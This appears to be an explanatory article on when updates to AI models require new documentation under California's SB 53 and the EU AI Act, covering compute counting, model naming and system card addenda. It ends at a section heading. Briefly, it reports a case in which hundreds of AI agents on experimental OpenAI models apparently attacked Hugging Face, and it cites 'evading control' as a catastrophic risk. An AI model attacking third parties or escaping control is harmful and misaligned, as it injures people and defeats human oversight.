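# Which AI model updates require new legal documentation, and which get only a voluntary system card addendum or nothing

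## How released AI models change, and which documents record it

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, in a fixed arrangement, called an architecture. Training sets the weights. During pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to shape how the model answers, reasons and refuses. The developer then makes the model available, usually running it on computers it owns or rents. People use it through an app, and other companies' software uses it through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers.

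After releasing a model, developers train it further, attach new tools, and adjust the filters around it. California and the European Union now require developers to write documents about their most capable models, and both have had to decide which later changes call for a new or revised document.

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "model". A person who uses a chatbot deals with the model's weights, but also with standing instructions, a search tool, filters and the software that connects them. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, including some duplicates, but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and a system of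 the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction matters because lawmakers have attached many duties to the model, and a developer can change much of what users get without changing the weights.

### The kinds of change

A new pre-training run is the largest change a developer can make. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a large pre-training run as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build a model's general capabilities. The run produces a new set of weights, and the developer almost always sells the result under a new name.

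Further post-training alters a model's existing weights. The result often appears as a point release, say from 6.1 to 6.2, but a version number is weak evidence of what the developer did. The November 2026 entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in OpenAI's *Changelog* describes what the two models are good for and how to call them, but not whether OpenAI pre-trained something new or trained an older model further. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026.

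Developers also use post-training to make specialised variants, which they offer alongside the original under separate names. OpenAI's *Models* lists GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding agents, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, for security research. However, a model with a new name may have the same weights as an existing one. The healthcare configurations that OpenAI released in November 2026 have separate names, such as gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, but OpenAI describes them as existing models paired with a harness (the software that runs a model and supplies it with material) for clinical questions.

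Distillation and compression both make a model cheaper to run. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model has its own weights and generally its own name, often with "mini" in it. Compression is usually done by quantisation, which stores each weight with less numerical precision. This saves memory and computing time but may reduce quality. Quantisation changes the stored weights without further training, and the developer can serve the compressed copy under the old name. The European Commission cites distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights as reasons why it is hard to distinguish one model from the next.

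Most of the other changes are made outside the weights. For example, a developer can change a chatbot's tone, or the subjects it will discuss, within minutes by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation.

Tools let a model act as well as write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists ten tools for that model, including web search, a code interpreter and computer use (operating a computer through its screen). A developer can add a tool to a model already in service without changing its weights or name. A model that could only describe how to fill in a web form can then fill it in.

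A developer can also let a model do more computation for each answer, typically by having it reason for longer. GPT-6 Astra has five settings for this, from "low" to "max". This computation happens while the model is answering, so it is not training compute. Whether it is reflected in a model's name is a marketing decision. OpenAI gave separate names to o1-pro and o3-pro, which it describes as versions of o1 and o3 with more compute, and its catalogue also lists GPT-5.5 Pro. For GPT-5.6, in July 2026, it instead introduced Pro as a mode of the existing model.

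Safeguards can also become tighter or looser. Many are separate programs, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers or monitors that track an agent's actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced monitoring that can stop a conversation for review. It loosens safeguards for approved security professionals through Daybreak Blue, an alias for general-purpose models with safeguards fitted to defensive work. Neither change has to alter the weights. Training the model to refuse more or less often is post-training, which does change them.

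| Change | Do the weights change? | Do users see a new name? |
|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run | Yes, entirely | Almost always |
| Further post-training | Yes | Often, as a point release |
| Specialised fine-tuned variant | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Yes; the small model has its own | Usually |
| Compression | Yes, through lost precision | Not necessarily |
| New system prompt | No | No |
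| New tools | No | Rarely |
| More computation per answer | No | Sometimes; often it is only a setting |
| Looser or tighter safeguards | Only if the developer trains them in | Sometimes, for special-access versions |

Some repairs do not fit the table. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models encoded images. It kept the names, did not say whether any weights had changed, and advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations. Test results from before the fix no longer applied to the service customers were using.

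### Snapshots and aliases

Software developers who build on a model need to know whether it will stay the same, so AI companies offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot name refers to one fixed version. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". An alias points to a snapshot, and the company can switch it to a different one at any time. Software that calls an alias may therefore start using a different model without any change to its own code.

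Names that move to newer snapshots can look like names that stay fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The name of the next release, claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to one fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with that generation. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the undated names point to whatever is newest. At xAI, the developer of Grok, a plain model name does point to the latest stable version, and only a name with a date stays fixed. xAI recommends the names that move to most users.

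Google gives the opposite advice for its Gemini models. It recommends a specific stable version for most production apps, though even stable models only "usually" don't change. It also offers "latest" aliases, which it switches to each new release of a given model variety with two weeks' notice. OpenAI's chat-latest alias follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it in June, August, October and November 2026. The changelog entries for those updates explain what the alias is for and recommend other models for production use, but they don't list what changed in each new snapshot.

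A snapshot also fixes only part of the system. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and to release any updated version under a new one. The promise does not cover the infrastructure around the weights, which Anthropic says includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word from the model's predictions). Anthropic warns that updates to this infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Customers who pin a snapshot can therefore still be affected by changes to the safeguards.

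App users have less information about which model they are using, because they pick a product name from a menu and the company decides which snapshot runs. Names therefore help very little with the legal questions, since a name can refer to different weights over time and the same weights can have more than one name.

### The documents

A system card is a developer's public account of a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Developers began publishing these cards voluntarily. An addendum is a shorter document that updates an earlier card and relies on it for everything else. Anthropic, for example, covered its Claude 3.5 models in an addendum to the Claude 3 model card.

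California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), available in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk across their models. A system card, which developers otherwise publish voluntarily, counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

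Much of the documentation that the EU AI Act requires for general-purpose AI models is not public. Providers must write technical documentation, some for companies that build on the model and some for regulators who ask for it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

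Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also submit a Model Report, which covers safety and security, for models with systemic risk. They send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that companies do this through a confidential platform. People outside the company and the AI Office may have no way to know that a Model Report has changed.

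### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition under which a change to a model creates a duty to write, update or publish a document. Lawmakers have used three kinds of trigger, based on the amount of compute, a judgement about how much the model has changed, and the calendar. SB 53 contains all three.

To apply a compute trigger, the developer counts the operations used in training and compares the total with a threshold in the law or in official guidance. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Those thresholds determine whether a model is covered at all. The clearest compute trigger for a change is the one-third rule in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

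Such a rule lets a company work out the answer before it starts. The European Commission considers training compute fairly easy to estimate, but concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The rule's weakness, as the table above shows, is that a new tool or a looser filter can add a lot to what people can do with the model without using any training compute.

A judgement trigger depends on an assessment of how much the model has changed. SB 53 applies one to models that are "substantially modified", a phrase the act neither defines nor ties to a number. Large developers must instead describe in their frameworks how they determine that a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. In principle, this kind of test can cover a change that uses little compute but has serious consequences, which a compute threshold would miss. It also leaves the first decision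 to the company that would have to write the report, and two companies could reasonably decide the same case differently.

The EU's duty to keep technical documentation up to date is harder to classify because it applies throughout a model's life and doesn't specify a date or an amount of change that requires a revision. In practice, the trigger is probably the provider's judgement, since the provider has to decide whether a model update has made the documentation inaccurate.

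Calendar triggers apply whether or not the model has changed. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. When the date arrives, it is hard to dispute that the review or summary is due, but a model can go through several versions between dates.

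### When the duties began

The main European change of 2026 was the AI Omnibus, an amending law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk AI systems as December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, August 2028. The law firm Cooley notes that the Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers to enforce them.

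- **2 August 2025:** The EU duties begin for providers of general-purpose models that reach the market after this date.
- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect, on the ordinary start date for new California statutes. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.
- **2 August 2026:** The AI Office begins to enforce the EU duties, with fines among its powers.
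- **1 January 2027:** Deadline for California's Department of Technology to recommend whether the state should update its definition of a frontier model. The review then recurs every year.
- **2 August 2027:** Deadline for providers to bring general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

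## Counting training compute to see whether a model is covered at all

SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply only to models that meet a definition, and both definitions depend on training compute. As long as a model stays outside both definitions, its developer can update it any number of times without having to produce a document under either law. A developer can calculate a model's training compute from records of how many chips it ran, for how long and how efficiently, but everyone else has to estimate it.

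### Estimating the total

The usual estimate of training compute, given in Taha Research Platform's *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments that developers divide text into. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, help predict the next token, and the other four help calculate how to adjust the weights once the right answer is known. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

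Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, which may be a small fraction of the total. Developers of closed models rarely publish the active count.

The 6ND formula works best for pre-training, where the developer knows in advance how much text it will train the model on. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on everything the model writes, writing accounts for about a quarter of the total. If the developer keeps only one token in four, writing takes about eight operations per parameter for each token kept, which is more than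 the six for training. Applying 6ND to the kept tokens therefore gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the computation used for writing. It also leaves out the grader, which may be a large model too.

Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by a model, causes a similar problem. The formula counts the compute used to train on the text but not the compute used to generate it. The latter depends on the size of the generating model, which may be much larger than the model being trained.

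### The three thresholds

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Effect of exceeding it | Compute that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose model, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text | All training compute |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | All training compute; recital 111 of the act mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning |
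| 10^26 | SB 53 | Makes a foundation model a frontier model | The original run plus the developer's later training |

GPT-3's training compute would pass the lowest threshold but fall short of the highest by a factor of more than 300. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

The thresholds differ in how firmly they settle a model's status. The Commission treats 10^23 as an indication that a model is general-purpose, so a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute went into it. Above 10^25, a provider can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing one. Under SB 53, a foundation model is a frontier model if and only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations,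 regardless of how capable it is. In the findings at the start of the act (AGORA copy), the legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then using evaluations and risk assessments to choose precautions. It also recommends combining compute with other measures. The EU can do this through its power to designate models, but SB 53's definition doesn't allow it.

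SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Chips can do arithmetic faster when they store each number with fewer bits, so a developer that trains at lower precision can reach 10^26 operations sooner on the same hardware.

### Adding later training to the total

SB 53 counts toward a model's total the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. An update can therefore bring a model under the law for the first time.

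Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens. This takes 8.0 × 10^25 operations by the formula, which is four-fifths of California's threshold. The developer later releases two updates, each after a round of reinforcement learning.

| Version | Compute added | Running total | Frontier model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 8.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
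| First update | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Second update | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

The second update used less compute than the first and an eighth as much as pre-training, but it makes the model a frontier model. Since the earlier versions were not frontier models, the updated model probably counts as a new frontier model, not a modified one. If so, the developer must publish a transparency report no matter how little the model has improved, and the meaning of "substantially modified" matters only from the next update. All three versions are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so neither update changes the model's status there.

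The total in this example exceeds the threshold by only 2%, which is less than the uncertainty about how to count reinforcement learning. Suppose that writing answers took a quarter of the compute in each round. A developer that left it out would add only 0.9 × 10^25 and 0.75 × 10^25, for a total of 9.65 × 10^25, and conclude that it owed no report. SB 53 probably doesn't allow this, because it counts compute for reinforcement learning, which requires the model to write answers. The act doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer has a better argument for leaving out the compute used to produce it.

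The phrase "other material modifications" is also undefined, but it has a limited effect on the compute total. A new tool, system prompt or separate safeguard uses no training compute, so it cannot bring a model above the threshold.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry companies will keep training compute just below 10^26 operations to avoid the act. Because compute is counted cumulatively, a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving training from pre-training to later updates. But the count starts at zero for a successor pre-trained from scratch, and better training methods may let that successor outperform the older model with less compute.

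### Fine-tuning another company's model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) considers whether a company that does so must add the original developer's pre-training compute to its own total. He thinks the act seems to require this. In his example, Airbnb, which makes extensive use of the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily tell whether Airbnb had become one.

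The act's definition of a frontier model supports Curl's reading, since it refers to changes to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same company built it. However, Curl doesn't discuss a phrase in the definition of a frontier developer, which covers someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose Airbnb spent 10^21 operations fine-tuning a model that had taken 1.1 × 10^26 to train. The result would be a frontier model, but Airbnb itself would have used only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. It could reasonably argue that it was not a frontier developer, and then nobody would owe a report on the fine-tuned version.

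Curl's reading would cover many companies that have little to do with frontier AI, including small ones. He describes SB 53 as applying to companies with revenue above $500 million, but the basic transparency report has no revenue threshold. Curl fears that under the narrower reading, application developers such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build on open weights and deploy models at or near the frontier with little oversight.

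As a compromise, Curl suggests counting all the compute behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. It would also make coverage depend on a judgement about what kind of business a company is in, which is harder to predict than whether a model meets a compute threshold.

California's legislators had tried a more precise rule in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gives one version of the definition, in which a fine-tuned version of a covered model was itself covered only if the fine-tuning passed a separate compute threshold and cost more than $10 million at market prices for cloud computing. Airbnb would have needed to check only its own spending on fine-tuning, provided it knew that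 the original model was covered. SB 53 has no equivalent, whereas the EU applies its one-third rule to changes to someone else's model.

### Distilling a large model into a small one

Curl points out that a distilled model (the "student") can rival the larger model it imitates (the "teacher") with far less training compute.

Suppose that a developer trains a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^26 operations. The teacher then writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a student with 20 billion parameters on them. There are at least three possible totals for the student:

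- **Its own training:** 1.2 × 10^24 operations.
- **Its own training and the writing of the text:** about 2.1 × 10^25, because the teacher uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes.
- **Both of these and the teacher's training:** about 3.2 × 10^26.

Only the last total is above California's threshold, and the wording of SB 53 gives little support for using it. The developer trained a separate model and didn't change the teacher's weights, so it is hard to call the student a modification of the teacher. In the EU, the choice between the first two totals matters more, because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts synthetic data generation, which would take this student past 10^25 FLOP and into the presumption of systemic risk.

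Curl argues that when a model is distilled from a larger one, California may need to count the compute used to train the larger model too. Otherwise a developer could train a large model, distil it, and release only the small one, which would have frontier capabilities but fall outside the act. He concedes that counting this compute would make it less clear what counts as a separate model, and that the compute would be as hard to trace as it is for open-weight models.

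The law would still apply to the teacher. A developer that released it would have to publish a transparency report on it. A large developer that kept it for internal use would have to manage the catastrophic risks of that use under its frontier AI framework and send summaries of its assessments to the state. But those summaries are confidential and concern the teacher. The student's users would have no right to a report on the student.

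### Which Claude models were above the threshold

A leading model is not necessarily above 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that these include models that set new performance records, which Kaplan attributes to rapid progress in training methods.

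SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward training compute, so a figure for pre-training alone would not have shown whether the models were covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes post-training.

SB 53 therefore did not require a transparency report for the models below the threshold, and would not have required one after an update unless the update took the model's total past 10^26. Anthropic's system cards for these models, and any addenda, were voluntary as far as that law is concerned. Anthropic may still have the general duties of a frontier developer, because those apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report applies separately to each frontier model.

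"Most" also leaves room for exceptions, and outsiders can only guess which models those are. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Kaplan's statement is consistent with higher totals for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the line, and Opus 5.0 possibly was too. If he is right, SB 53 required reports for Anthropic's most capable public models and for few of the others.

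Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how much these guesses depend on their inputs. He had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, working partly from Anthropic's prices and assumptions about its profit margins and how efficiently it used its chips. After Kaplan's statement he revised the inputs:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
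| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Compute from 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The first estimate is three times the threshold and the second is about a quarter below it, though both use plausible inputs. Estimates for other developers are also uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people believe xAI completed a run of 10^27 operations, while other estimates put it closer to 10^26.

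In March 2025, Anthropic corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Kaplan's new data show how much developers can improve a model with updates at that scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, as Radar Digital reports. These models came out before SB 53 took effect, but if a developer released a similar series today and stayed below 10^26, the act would not require a report on any of them.

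A transparency report doesn't have to state a model's training compute. So when a developer publishes nothing about an update, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or the model was never covered.

### California's review of the definition

The California Department of Technology's annual review, first due by 1 January 2027, covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The state's register entry for the first recommendations, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August 2026.

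The act only lets the Department advise the Legislature on updating the definition, so any change to the 10^26 threshold needs a new law. Curl writes that the Department can update the definition itself, which the act does not allow. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments replaced that power with the Department's annual report.

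There is pressure to change the compute threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models with unnecessary regulation. Kaplan's statement suggests that the present definition may be too narrow, at least for a law that aims to cover the frontier. Lowering the threshold would bring in more Claude models, but also older and weaker models that used their compute less efficiently.

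The act directs the Department to favour simple definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on compute is fairly simple and fairly easy to apply before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify unless developers publish their totals, as the fourfold change in Nesov's estimate shows.

California is also considering rules that would depend less on the definition. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations from a different body, the Government Operations Agency. They include baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the Legislature adopted these recommendations, a company could have to submit models below 10^26 for testing even if it owed no transparency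 report.

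## California's SB 53: a report for each substantially modified frontier model

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12(c)). A developer that updates a model that has passed 10^26 operations must therefore decide whether the change is substantial enough to require a new report.

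### Who owes a report, and when

Every frontier developer must publish the report, but large frontier developers must include more in it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first passed that figure in 2026 could therefore publish the shorter report with an update in December 2026, but would have to publish the longer one with an update in January 2027.

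The report's deadline and required contents are the same for a new model as for a substantially modified one. A developer therefore gains nothing by presenting a new model as an update, unless it also argues that the update is too small to count as a substantial modification. If a developer points an existing alias at a substantially modified snapshot, it must publish a report even if it announces nothing and customers see no new name.

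Under the act, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

| Who gets the updated model | Is this deployment? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | No |
| An outside laboratory that tests it for dangerous capabilities | No |
| A few customers in a paid preview | Yes |
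| A few customers whose main task is to give feedback | Arguable |
| All users of an app or API | Yes |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Yes |

Giving an updated model to even one outside customer is enough to require a report. If a developer gives the model to twenty paying companies in March and to everyone else in April, the report is due in March. The "primary purpose" test is open to some dispute, because companies often run previews both to earn money and to learn how a model performs. The act also doesn't specify whether an affiliate, such as a parent company, is a third party.

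The exclusion of internal use can leave models used in an attack without a transparency report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a November 2026 case against OpenAI, describes an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents carried it out over roughly two and a half days, running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models that the company was testing in its own research environment. Unless OpenAI had also given those versions to outsiders for some other purpose, it owed no transparency report on them, however much they differed from its released models.

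### What goes into the report

Every frontier developer's report must include:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses, and any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use.

A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, conducted under its frontier AI framework;
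- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

Neither list includes a description of the change, so a developer can publish a complete report without saying what it modified or how the new version compares with the old one. A small developer must change only the release date from its previous report, unless the update adds a language, a kind of output or a use.

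The risk summaries are also narrow, covering only catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If an update makes a chatbot worse at medical advice, the developer doesn't have to mention it.

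Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A large developer does not need a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. Instead, it must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them.

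An update doesn't trigger a summary, so a large developer could use a heavily modified model internally for almost three months before the next summary was due. The rule requires a summary of "any" assessments, so it doesn't itself require the developer to carry one out if none exist. The framework must describe how the developer assesses internal risk, so how often and how thoroughly the developer does this depends largely on what it has written there.

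### A phrase without a definition

The act defines twelve terms, but "substantially modified" is not one of them. Subdivision (a)(6) instead requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they determine that a model has changed enough to require a report. These descriptions differ, as the next section shows.

It is unclear how much power (a)(6) gives developers. On one reading, the Legislature delegated the question to them, so an update is substantial if it meets the developer's own test. On the other, (a)(6) only requires the developer to explain its method, and a court could still find that the method gave the wrong answer.

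The second reading fits the text better, because the duty to report also applies to smaller frontier developers, which don't have to publish a framework or any test. If only a framework could define "substantially modified", the term would have no meaning for them. But a court would have little to guide it in setting an independent standard, and might well give weight to a test that a developer had published in advance and applied consistently.

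Other parts of the act offer a few clues:

- **"Material" modifications.** The definition of a frontier model counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Courts usually presume that different words in a statute have different meanings. A round of fine-tuning can therefore probably be material, and add to the compute total, without being substantial enough to require a report.
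- **The purpose of the report.** Most of what large developers must add concerns catastrophic risk, and the act tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. This supports treating an update as substantial if it could change the risk assessment, even if it used little compute.
- **The meaning of "model".** The act defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs from its input. This resembles common definitions of an AI system, so one could argue that a new tool or a looser filter modifies the model. However, the act elsewhere refers to a frontier model "in combination with other software", which suggests that the surrounding software is something separate.

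The act also doesn't specify which earlier version a developer should compare an update with. If a developer releases five small updates in a year, each may be an insubstantial change from the one before, even though the fifth differs greatly from the version in the last report. A developer that compares each update only with the one before it might never have to publish another report.

A large developer can also change its test. It has 30 days after making a material modification to its framework to publish the new text and a justification. It could adopt a narrower test on Monday, release an update without a report on Tuesday, and publish the new test four weeks later, after the deadline for the report had passed. If the act sets an independent standard, the new test wouldn't excuse a missing report.

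### How the phrase entered the bill

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The bill's author added the transparency duties only in July, drawing on recommendations from a working group the governor had convened, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

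Lawmakers kept the phrase "substantially modified" from the July text while changing much of the text around it. The first analysis to cover the phrase is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), from the 16 July hearing. It includes the text as amended on 8 July and further amendments that Wiener had accepted.

| | July 2025 drafts | Enacted act |
|---|---|---|
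| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, with room to exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk | Frontier models only |
| Developer's test for an update | When it is modified enough "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report" | When it is modified enough to require the report |
| Risk information in the report | Results of assessments, and reasons for deciding to deploy | Summaries of assessments and results |
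| Internal-use assessments | Published on the developer's website | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Developer must report it to the Attorney General | No separate duty |

The first change probably exempted the most updates from the law. Under the July drafts, a company that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations could have had to report on its smaller models as well. The enacted law requires reports only on models that exceed that threshold themselves. According to Kaplan, this excludes most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

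The rule on danger thresholds would have given developers a second reason to report an update. Developers set these thresholds themselves, for example at the point where a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The July amendments classed reaching one for the first time as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the state within 15 days. This would have applied to an update that took a model past a threshold, even if the developer considered the modification insubstantial. The enacted law does not include reaching a threshold in its list of critical safety incidents.

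The bill went back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that members had substantially amended it on the Assembly floor since the July hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). By then the bill had nearly its final wording. In its analysis for the September hearing, the committee listed how lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. It did not explain in either that analysis or the July one what would make a modification substantial. In the September analysis, it noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, which supports the view that lawmakers meant to leave developers considerable freedom.

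The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted the bill to make clear that a developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. Lawmakers didn't add that clarification. The original developer probably doesn't have to report on such a version anyway, because that duty belongs to the frontier developer that deploys it.

### Whether an addendum can serve as the report

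The act lets developers publish the required information "as part of a larger document", so a system card can serve as the transparency report. This suits new models, since most leading developers publish a card for them anyway, but for updates they often publish only an addendum.

An addendum that only refers back to the older card can't be enough, because that card doesn't contain the new version's release date. It is less clear whether an addendum is enough if it gives the date and describes some new tests but relies on the older card for the languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer could argue that the two documents, if linked, form one larger document. But the act requires a report "containing all of the following", and the addendum alone would not contain all of it. The developer can avoid this argument by repeating the basic items in the addendum, which would take less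 than a page.

Referring back to the older card is riskier for the risk summaries, because a large developer must summarise assessments of the model it is deploying, and the older card describes tests on an earlier version. The earlier results may still be a good guide, for instance if the update only changed the model's tone. But that is a judgement about the new version, so the developer should probably state and justify it in the addendum.

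The July drafts let a developer reuse an earlier explanation of why it had decided to deploy a model if its rationale had "not materially changed". The enacted act has no such rule, but lawmakers also removed the requirement to explain the decision, so the rule's absence is weak evidence of whether they wanted to allow reuse.

SB 53 also limits the reuse of old results by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer that presented old results as if they described a much more capable version could break this rule, even if its addendum contained every required item. The act makes an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

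### When the framework requires no new assessment

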